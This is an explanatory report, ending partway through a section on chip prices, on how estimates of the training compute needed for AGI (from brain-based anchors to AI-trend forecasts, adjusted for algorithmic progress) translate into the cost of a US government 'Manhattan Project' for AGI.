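# How uncertainty about the compute needed for AGI affects the budget of a national AGI program

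## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a certain amount of compute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A national AGI program would be a government's attempt to build one, much as the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes such a program its top recommendation. Congress created the twelve-member Commission in 2000 to report on the national security side of trade with China. In November 2024, its members voted unanimously to ask Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They wanted the executive branch to have multiyear contracting authority, and the funding to use it, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They also wanted AI goods to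 have a "DX rating", which is a priority claim on suppliers under defense procurement rules.

The Commission's 2025 list of recommendations opened instead with a single federal body for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Descriptions of what an AGI program would include also differ. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, describe a program with three features: the US government starts it, it pools the private sector's AI chips, and its spending on computing reaches the share of GDP that Manhattan or Apollo took at their peak. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo, which would also fund education, data infrastructure, power plants and safety research. Much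 of the budget for Chessen and Martell's program would therefore not depend on how hard AGI is to train, while the budget for Berg and Ho's would go mostly to computing.

The Commission's recommendation contains neither a sum of money nor an amount of computing, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at the sum without the amount. There is no earlier AGI whose cost planners could use as a guide. They can instead start from a compute requirement, which is the amount of computation they assume would be enough to train such a system. From that they can work out how many chips would have to run for how long, and then price the chips, the buildings and the electricity. Published figures for the compute requirement run from about 1e27 to well over 1e30 operations, a spread of more than a thousandfold.

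### Counting operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's outputs, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A training run is one long job of this kind, spread across many chips, and its compute is the total number of FLOP it takes.

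Compute totals are too long to write out, so the field writes 1e27 for 10 to the power 27, which is a 1 followed by 27 zeros. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the example of 5.3e25, which is 5.3 times 10 to the power 25. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e30 is three orders of magnitude larger than 1e27, or a thousand times as much, although the notation makes the difference look small.

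FLOP is an amount of computation, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, and people often confuse the two. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a rated speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s. No training run reaches that speed, because chips sit idle while they wait for data or for other chips to finish. The share of the rated speed that a run achieves is its utilization, which Berg and Ho put at 40 percent. At that utilization, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.4e26 FLOP, which is the product of the number of chips, their rated speed, the utilization and the number of seconds.

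That is close to the largest training runs on the public record. By Berg and Ho's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4e26. Grok 3 was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in the dataset behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho's research organization, which keeps the most widely used records of AI training runs. The commonly cited figure for Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, is about 5e26 FLOP. The table below also includes two more models and two legal thresholds, all taken from Kumar and Manning. The thresholds are the level at which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and the one in the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days.

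| Point on the scale | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 1e25 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5e25 | 2.4 |
| AI Diffusion Framework threshold | 1e26 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 4e26 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 24 |
| A low assumption for AGI | 1e27 | 48 |
| A high assumption for AGI | 1e30 | 48,000 |

The low assumption is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so a government would be paying for something a private company could more or less do already. The high assumption is two thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4, which is far beyond anything on record.

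Nearly all of these figures are outsiders' estimates, since companies disclose little. Sometimes a developer only rules out a figure, as when Anthropic told one writer that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. Searches turn up no FLOP estimates for OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models of 2026, and the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, include none. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts the running record in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, but warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and open to revision. Another model may well have overtaken Grok 4 as the record holder by now.

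OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave one hint about the size of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026. He said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that AI training uses), as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A chip count alone does not determine the FLOP, because the length of the run matters just as much. But if those newer chips were three times as fast as an H100 and the other numbers in the example above stayed the same, a 100-day run would use roughly 1e27 FLOP. The historical trend gives a higher figure. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest runs grew 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would rise from Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP to more than 4e27 by the autumn of 2026. Neither calculation is an estimate of Astra's compute, but they suggest that the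 bottom of the AGI range is near the compute of today's largest runs, and perhaps already below it.

### Final run, research compute, adjusted compute

If someone says that AGI needs 1e28 FLOP, the number could refer to any of three quantities, and confusing them can easily make a budget wrong by a factor of ten.

The compute needed for AGI usually means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the term this way, and this is what the table above lists. Before the final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, do trial runs to prepare for the big one (Epoch AI notes that the industry calls these "derisking runs") and train models that they never release. All of this is research compute, and a government would have to pay for it too.

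Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. This estimate includes experiments and is based on OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is also a reason to be cautious about starting from FLOP at all. Training compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do, and Epoch AI treats it as one, but GPT-5 was a newer flagship with a smaller final run.

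In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of AI developers' R&D compute spending went to final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted the FLOP to dollars at the going price of chip time, and divided by the disclosed spending. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's share is high largely because of one family of video models. Excluding the final runs for those models lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research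 behind the models from total spending.

Taken at face value, these shares mean that compute for the whole research effort costs between four and ten times as much as compute for the final run. However, they come from only three companies and have wide error bars. They are also shares of dollars, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, the final run's share of the actual FLOP is probably higher. The dollar share is the useful one for a government budget, since the government pays for idle chips too. A government may not need to explore as much as OpenAI did, because a program that pooled what the companies already know could perhaps skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for a similar effect, reasoning that companies behind the frontier can copy what works, and found that MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not.

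Reports about a company's "compute" often refer instead to its whole stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's usage at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with the year's compute split roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. Running continuously for a year at 40 percent utilization, which is generous for anything except a final training run, this fleet would perform about 2e28 FLOP. That is about forty times the training compute of Grok 4, so the size of a company's fleet is a poor guide to the size of its largest model.

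The remaining quantity is algorithm-adjusted compute, which many writers call effective compute. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so to compare runs from different years, forecasters estimate how much compute each result would have taken with the algorithms of one fixed year. For example, a company might train a model in 2026 with 1e27 FLOP, using methods that need only a tenth of the operations that 2023 methods needed for the same result. In 2023 terms, that run counts as 1e28 FLOP.

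For a budget, the conversion has to go the other way. If a forecaster thinks that AGI would take 1e30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, then under the same invented numbers a government that trains in 2026 has to buy 1e29 FLOP. If its planners overlook the words "with 2023 algorithms", they will ask for ten times as much chip time as they need. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who reads that a company has reached 1e28 FLOP in adjusted terms, and who believes that AGI takes 1e28 actual operations, will conclude that AGI has arrived when the chips have performed only a tenth of that number. Because the compute requirement falls as algorithms improve, an estimate is of little use for budgeting unless it states which year's algorithms it assumes.

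### Which AGI?

Most statements of the requirement omit the standard of capability as well as the year. The Commission's definition contains two standards: AGI is "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that did accounts as well as a decent accountant, and everything else at a similar level, would meet the first standard but not the second. Congress could fund either kind of system, but the two would probably differ in cost.

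Other uses of the term "AGI" differ more widely. Some people mean a system that can take over the work of a software engineer. A more demanding definition is a system that matches professionals in all non-physical work, which adds law, management, scientific research and every other desk job. The most demanding definition is full automation of the economy, including nursing, plumbing and harvesting crops.

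If algorithms are held fixed, the order of the compute requirements follows from the definitions. A system that can do all non-physical work can also write software, so the smallest training run that produces it must be at least as large as the smallest run that produces an automated programmer. Similarly, a single system that can do all the work in the economy needs at least as large a training run as one that can do all non-physical work. The definitions don't determine how large these gaps are, and people can reasonably disagree about their size.

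One reason to expect a large gap is that programming gives faster feedback than many other kinds of work. A computer can run a piece of code and check at once whether it works, while a legal strategy or a management decision may take months to prove good or bad. Physical work is harder still to learn, because the internet is full of text but has very little data on how a pipe feels when the thread is about to strip. The gap may be smaller if skills carry over, so that a training run large enough to produce a first-rate programmer uses most of the compute needed to produce a lawyer. Automated programmers might also find better algorithms, in which case the later and harder systems would take fewer actual operations than people would guess today.

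At the level of full automation, the training figure also covers less of what a country would have to pay for. Neither the 1e27 nor the 1e30 figure includes the cost of building the robots or of the chips needed to run the finished systems for as long as they work.

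## How much compute do forecasters think AGI needs, and why do they disagree?

High estimates of the compute AGI needs are mostly based on comparisons with the human brain, while low estimates are mostly based on recent AI systems. The two kinds of estimate also tend to be expressed in different units, which makes them look further apart than they are.

### Estimates that start from the brain

Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known brain comparison in 2020, at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, on the theory that the same amount should be enough to train a machine. Epoch AI points out in a guide to her method that this question has no single obvious interpretation. Cotra therefore used six, which she called biological anchors.

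The simplest estimate, the lifetime anchor, is based on how much computation a human brain does while growing up. A common estimate of the brain's speed is 1e15 operations per second, and a person of about 32 has lived for 1e9 seconds, which gives 1e24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that and did not produce an AGI, so 1e24 is clearly too low for the methods of 2022. Cotra had already adjusted for machines often being less efficient than their natural counterparts, which raised her median for this anchor to about 1e28 FLOP. She still gave it only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

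Other anchors add a further factor, which is how long the system has to wait for feedback. Suppose that a system learns from examples, and that each example ends when the system finds out how well it did. If the task is to guess the next word, a second is plenty. If the task is to run a sales campaign, feedback may take months, and the system has to keep computing all the while. The training compute is then

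operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example.

Suppose, for illustration, that a brain-sized network runs at 1e15 operations per second and needs 1e15 training examples. Training takes 1e30 FLOP if each example lasts one second, 3.6e33 if it lasts an hour, and about 3e37 if it lasts a year. The estimate therefore varies by more than seven orders of magnitude depending on how long the network must run before it gets feedback on each example, and nobody in 2020 had much evidence about how long that would be.

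The evolution anchor, which counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, gives the highest estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts it at 1e45 FLOP, although the figure usually quoted from Cotra is nearer 1e41. No government could buy either amount. With the uncertainty around each anchor included, Cotra's estimates range from roughly 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. She combined the six anchors in a weighted average, with 10 percent of the weight reserved for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

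Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, adds a simulation of how spending, better chips and better software would bring the world to the required compute. Davidson gave each uncertain input a range of values, and the simulation draws from those ranges many times. The median requirement for AGI is about 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In an aggressive variant of the same model, different inputs alone lower the median by a factor of 100,000, to about 1e31 FLOP.

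Davidson also estimated how much more compute it would take to get from a somewhat useful AI to one that can do every task. He weighed seven considerations, including how animal behavior changes with brain size. His central guess was that going from an AI that can do 1 percent of tasks to one that can do 20 percent takes 100 times as much compute, and that reaching 100 percent takes another 10,000 times as much.

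Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Its central estimate of the compute needed for full automation is reportedly about 1e36.5 FLOP, or 3e36, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson and GATE both set the requirement by Cotra's method. The three high estimates are therefore largely one estimate with different adjustments, and GATE's does not independently confirm Davidson's.

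### Estimates that start from AI systems

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its estimate on text prediction rather than the brain. Language models' errors in predicting human writing shrink fairly regularly as compute increases. The Direct Approach extends this trend to estimate how much compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even over something as long as a scientific paper. A model that can imitate such work can presumably do it. But imitation is an inefficient way to learn a job, so the estimate is better read as an upper bound.

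Matthew Barnett read it that way in a 2023 forecast that drew on this approach, and he adjusted it down by a few orders of magnitude. His distribution centered on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If that distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval runs from about 1e27 to about 1e37. The low figures are inside that range too, though people who cite Barnett for a high requirement seldom mention this.

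In 2025, John Crox kept Davidson's model but changed its starting point. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and put their training at about 1e27 FLOP in algorithm-adjusted terms. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute, and a system at 2.5 percent has already covered a little of that gap. Crox therefore estimated that full automation would take about 2e32 FLOP, compared with 1e36 in Davidson's version. If the 2024 systems could automate only 1 percent of tasks, the estimate would be 5e32, so it depends much less on that guess than on the size of the gap, which Crox took from Davidson in his central case.

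The best-known low figures come from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the numbers. OpenBrain's first model, Agent-0, takes 1e27 FLOP, Agent-1 takes 4e27 and Agent-2 takes 2e28. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 1e28 during 2027. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in early 2027 and the best AI researchers by the third quarter, which puts the compute needed for automated AI research at about 3e28 FLOP.

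Dean derived these figures from the supply of chips, not from what an automated researcher needs. For Agent-1, he started with a world stock equal to 18 million H100s, gave OpenBrain 9 percent of it, and assumed that 40 percent of that share would go to training. This leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform about 4e27 FLOP over eight months at 30 percent utilization. The scenario's writers believed on other grounds that automated researchers would arrive by 2027, and Dean estimated how much compute a leading company might have by then. He called his breakdown of how the company would use its chips "a best guess not an informed forecast".

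AI 2027 also slightly overestimated how quickly training compute would grow. It projected that Agent-0 would finish training at 1e27 FLOP in May 2025, but the largest publicly known training runs that year, Grok 3 and Grok 4, used about half that much or less.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* derives the compute requirement by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than by comparing AI with the brain. The requirement is in algorithm-adjusted units, which count software progress as well as hardware, and the published forecasts are dates. To convert the requirement into a number of chips, a reader has to decide separately how much of the progress will come from software. Software contributes the larger share in most of the model's simulations.

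*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reduces that approach from 33 parameters to 8. In its model, the automated share of AI research and development rises along an S-shaped curve as algorithm-adjusted compute grows. METR guesses that going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much algorithm-adjusted compute. By the same curve, going from 50 to 99 percent would take between about a thousand and 240 million times as much. The ends of that range are unlikely, since METR gives more weight to the middle. Still, a forecast that starts from current AI systems can evidently be almost as uncertain as one that starts from worms.

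METR's note gives no total in FLOP, but its growth assumptions imply that the compute available to developers will rise roughly two hundredfold between January 2026 and mid-2032. If the largest training run grew by the same factor from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, it would reach about 1e29. So forecasts that AI research will be automated within the next several years seem to imply final training runs of about 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP, though these figures are mostly by-products of the forecasts.

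### Converting between algorithm years

In a 2023 exchange about Barnett's forecast, a critic objected that its compute estimate was far too high. The critic wrote that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been about two orders of magnitude of compute, and that two more steps of that size seemed a reasonable guess for transformative AI. That would be about 2e29 FLOP. Barnett replied that GPT-4 also had better algorithms, which made the step worth about three orders of magnitude. His estimate of 1e32 FLOP was only about 2.3 of these larger steps beyond GPT-4. The two therefore disagreed by about a third of a step, even though their FLOP figures differed by a factor of 500.

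Much of the published spread arises because forecasters count compute differently. Dean's figures count the operations that chips would actually perform in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Davidson's figure is the number of operations needed with 2022 algorithms. Cotra's anchors use another base year. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020.

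To turn an estimate into operations that a government would have to buy, one divides it by the improvement in algorithms since the base year:

FLOP needed in a given year = stated requirement ÷ (yearly improvement)^(years since the base year).

Davidson's median estimate is 1e36 with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year, the requirement for a training run in 2030 falls by a factor of 3 to the power 8, or 6,561, to about 1.5e32. If they get six times as efficient every year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 million, to about 6e29. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates and assumes that Crox's figure is stated in 2022 algorithms, like the model he revised.

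| Estimate | As stated | Algorithms of | FLOP in 2030 at 3x a year | FLOP in 2030 at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, median | 1e36 | 2022 | 1.5e32 | 6e29 |
| Davidson, aggressive | 1e31 | 2022 | 1.5e27 | 6e24 |
| Crox, central | 2e32 | 2022 | 3e28 | 1.2e26 |
| Barnett, center | 1e32 | 2023 | 4.6e28 | 3.6e26 |

At threefold improvement, Crox's and Barnett's figures are 3e28 to 4e28 FLOP, almost exactly what AI 2027 gives for its last models. Davidson's median is still far higher, and no known plan would reach it by 2030 at that rate. Some entries in the last column are smaller than the training runs of 2025, which is possible because a 2030 run would use better methods. Requirements that low would make a government program rather pointless. At sixfold improvement, the aggressive variant of Davidson's model puts the requirement at only about 1.3e27 FLOP in 2027, and a private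 company would reach that before the government did.

Forecasts depend heavily on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year, and forecasters have set that rate much too low before. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer FLOP, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test, and no such test exists for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten puts her rate, and Davidson's, at about 1.3x a year, compared with 3x in Epoch AI's later data. At 1.3x, Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP would still be 1.2e35 in 2030.

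Cotra's reasoning was sensible, and she had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. But she measured progress on image classification, which was an easy task by then. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the easiest improvements, and hard ones, where much remains to improve. METR now assumes algorithmic progress of 5x a year, but calls its estimates "still highly uncertain".

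The formula is hard to trust over long periods. Applied to the lifetime anchor, a threefold improvement each year would cut the requirement from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1.7e23 by 2030, which is less than it took to train GPT-3. Hardly anyone believes that better methods could produce an AGI with GPT-3's training compute. Cotra allowed the lifetime anchor to fall by only two orders of magnitude in total, because she thought there was limited room to improve on how efficiently children learn. A single yearly rate also ignores that some improvements only help large models and others help less as models grow. *GATE* lists its use of one number for all algorithmic progress among its limitations.

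Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute growth slows around 2030 because money or electricity runs short, algorithmic progress may slow too. The conversion would then overstate the gains from better algorithms in the years when a large national program would be training its model.

Forecasters also measure algorithm-adjusted compute differently. In the AI Futures model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 counts as a ten-thousandfold increase. Epoch AI's data, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, show algorithm-adjusted compute growing 10.7-fold a year, or about three hundredfold over the same period. The AI Futures figure is closer to a measure of how much better GPT-5 is at programming. A planner who combined one group's compute requirement with the other's conversion rate could be off by more than a factor of ten.

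### What is left after the conversion

Even at the same yearly rate, Davidson's median is more than three orders of magnitude above Barnett's center, partly because they define the goal differently. Barnett and Cotra were forecasting transformative AI, which is usually a lower bar than AGI. The blog Cold Takes, in a lay summary of Cotra's report, defines it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", such as systems that automate the work behind scientific and technological progress. Davidson's AGI has to be able to do practically everything, and his model adds one order of magnitude for the difference. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is narrower still. It is an "automated coder", which an AGI company would keep using even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so.

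Davidson's central guess is that an AI that can do a fifth of all tasks needs ten thousand times less compute than one that can do all of them. Different definitions of AGI could therefore be enough to explain most of the gap between forecasts of 1e28 and 1e32 FLOP.

People also disagree about whether the brain is a useful guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued that the anchors had little to do with how engineers would build an AGI. He expected that either current methods would work sooner than Cotra predicted or researchers would first find better ones, which would make the calculation irrelevant. The anchors also include both a human childhood and the history of evolution, and if both are reasonable ways to answer the same question, the question may be a bad one.

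Still, the forecasts have done better than their premises would suggest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the brain's operations per second around the year 2000 and predicted AGI for the late 2020s. The AI Futures team considers this a surprisingly good record, though it now prefers another method. Cotra's model is also not very sensitive to its odder anchors. Astral Codex Ten reports that discarding every anchor except a human brain with feedback over hours to days barely changes the dates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. This is reassuring about the average but less so for a budget, because a government pays for a particular number of FLOP and the anchors disagree about that number by many orders of magnitude.

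The largest remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI systems begin to do AI research. If a program trains an automated researcher with 2e28 FLOP, and thousands of copies of it then find better algorithms, the compute needed for a complete AGI would fall much faster than 3x or 6x a year. In Dean's forecast, AI systems multiply the speed of AI research by 4 in early 2027, by 50 in the third quarter and by 2,000 at the end of the year. On those assumptions, it hardly matters whether full automation would have taken 1e32 or 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, because a government would only have to pay to train the automated researcher.

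METR's model is designed to exclude much of this acceleration. It assumes that AI never fully automates research and that the tasks only people can do remain a bottleneck. Even so, in most of its simulations AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. The reason to doubt the acceleration is again the compute needed for experiments, since even a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Dean himself expects experiments to take up 35 percent of OpenBrain's compute by the end of 2027, up from 4 percent in 2024. There is little data on how far good judgment can substitute for experiments.

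### What 2025 and 2026 did to the high estimates

The progress of the last two years is stronger evidence against late AGI dates than against high compute requirements, because AGI could still arrive soon even if it would take a lot of compute with old algorithms. Davidson's requirement of 1e36 FLOP is about 10.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. If algorithm-adjusted compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly as Cotra and Davidson expected, closing that gap takes 19 years and AGI arrives in the early 2040s. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, closing the gap takes a little over ten years, until about 2033. Neither date counts any help from AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers, and the AI Futures team says that GATE's median settings give 2034.

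Weaker evidence also suggests that the requirement itself is too high. METR assumes that AI could automate between 25 and 50 percent of AI research and development in January 2026. On Davidson's scale, a system that has passed 20 percent needs at most four orders of magnitude more compute to reach full automation. If the largest training runs of 2026 use about 1e27 FLOP, full automation would need no more than about 1e31 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. Davidson's median, converted to 2026 algorithms at 3x a year, is 1.2e34 FLOP. By this rough estimate, the old median is about a thousand times too high.

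A decent defense of the high figure is that AI research is not representative of the economy. It is largely programming, where feedback is fast and developers have concentrated their efforts. The automated share of all work is surely much lower, and if it is still only a few percent, the remaining distance on Davidson's scale is five orders of magnitude or more. Barnett made a related point in 2023 when he added about four years to his forecast because robots were so unimpressive. METR's figure of 25 to 50 percent also rests on what METR calls "basically educated guesses" rather than measurement.

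Defenders can also question whether the recent gains can be repeated. Part of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program grades its attempts. Developers started with very little of it, so they could multiply the amount many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. Another increase by the same factor would cost far more than all of today's training. Progress could depend on such gains more than the smooth trend lines suggest. Astral Codex Ten does find a break in the trend in 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering, but considers it minor and finds that progress since 2020 has otherwise been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed.

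Forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. The AI Futures team's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because the team expected less help from AI before that point. Within three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly in response to results from newly evaluated models. AI academics have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, their median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

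The academics answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, and their answers also varied greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. Kokotajlo's date is for programming alone, so it would be earlier than a date for AGI even if he and the academics agreed about everything else. They probably don't, but it's impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the academics had in mind a high compute requirement or an obstacle that no amount of compute would remove. The AI Futures team is also less confident than its medians may suggest. When the December model came out, Eli Lifland, one of its developers, put his own median in 2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085.

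## How does a compute figure become a cost?

Once planners have settled on a compute requirement, and on the year whose algorithms it assumes, turning it into dollars is mostly multiplication. Berg and Ho give all the inputs in a note to their article of July 2025. Their calculation starts with a sum of money and works out how much training it buys:

FLOP = dollars × hardware share × price-performance × seconds × utilization × precision gain.

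A government needs the reverse calculation, so it helps to work out how many operations the formula gives for one dollar.

Berg and Ho assume that 80 cents of each dollar spent goes to hardware. At mid-2025 prices, a dollar of hardware bought 2.2e10 FLOP/s, equivalent to about $45,000 per H100, so 80 cents buys 1.76e10 FLOP/s. They expect price-performance to improve 1.3-fold a year, so a dollar buys 1.3 times as much speed in the second year as in the first, and 1.69 times as much in the third. Their program spends the same amount in each of the three years, so a dollar buys an average of 1.33 times the first-year speed, or 2.34e10 FLOP/s.

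Once all the hardware is in place, the cluster trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization. The last input is a factor of two for lower numerical precision. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 is less precise, but it lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second, and each one still counts as a FLOP. The product of these inputs is about 1.6e17 FLOP per dollar, so 1e18 FLOP costs about $6.2.

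Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program spends $244 billion a year, or $732 billion over three years, which buys 1.2e29 FLOP. The table applies the same cost per FLOP to the range of published compute requirements. The last column uses a US GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by Berg and Ho's numbers.

| Final training run (FLOP) | Cost at $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
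| 1e27 | $6.2 billion | 0.02% |
| 1e28 | $62 billion | 0.2% |
| 1e29 | $620 billion | 2% |
| 1e30 | $6.2 trillion | 20% |

These shares are now slightly too high because GDP has kept growing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

Private companies already spend sums like those in the first three rows. xAI's Colossus 2 site cost around $35.8 billion, including hardware, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* At $6.2 per 1e18 FLOP, that would pay for a run of nearly 6e27 FLOP. A 1e29 FLOP run would cost a little less than the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A 1e30 FLOP run would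 cost about nine times that $670 billion, or nearly 7 percent of GDP a year even if the government spread the cost over three years.

The costs rise in proportion to compute because the formula uses the same price per chip even when the order is ten times as large. A constant price is probably wrong for the last row and doubtful for the one above it.

The rate also depends on when the government buys. With Berg and Ho's inputs, a program would pay $8.2 per 1e18 FLOP if it bought everything in the first year and $4.9 if it bought everything in the third.

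### How solid are the inputs?

The 80 percent hardware share may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. That is a hardware share of 68 percent, which would raise the rate to a little over $7.

However, buildings and substations outlast chips. In its model of yearly data center costs, Epoch AI charges 24 percent of the price of servers and networking to each year of use, but only 13 percent of the price of the facility. Applied to the $30 billion for hardware and the $14 billion for the rest, those percentages make hardware 80 percent of the yearly cost, compared with 68 percent of the up-front cost. A government that has to pay for the whole site up front should use the 68 percent figure. The 80 percent figure is appropriate for working out what a year of computing costs.

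The assumption that 8-bit arithmetic doubles chip speed is less certain. When Denain and Wu estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's models, they treated only MiniMax-M2 as an 8-bit model, and they assumed its chips ran about 1.5 times as fast as they would at 16 bits. If a government had to train entirely at 16 bits, the rate would be $12.4.

Denain and Wu were also more pessimistic about utilization. They assumed 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training, partly because the chips were H800s, which have the H100's rated speed but slower memory and connections. They assumed much lower utilization for reinforcement learning, because the model spends a lot of that time generating attempts. Cost per FLOP is inversely proportional to utilization, so a program that achieved 20 percent would pay twice as much per FLOP as one that achieved 40 percent.

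### What newer chips do to the price

Nvidia has followed the H100 with two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. A 2025 estimate from an online forum, based on a larger version of Rubin called Rubin Ultra and planned for 2027, gave a much lower price than Berg and Ho's. The assumptions were that each rack, a cabinet of closely connected chips, would perform 1.6e18 16-bit operations per second and cost about $12 million, including its share of the data center. At 40 percent utilization, 30,000 such racks would perform 2e29 FLOP in four months. They would cost $360 billion, or $1.8 per 1e18 FLOP.

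That now looks optimistic. The same estimate put an ordinary Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs, at about $5 million with the data center included. In 2026, analysts at Morgan Stanley put the rack alone at $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the Blackwell rack before it, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. In June, analysts at the research firm Bernstein went up to $9.1 million, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*

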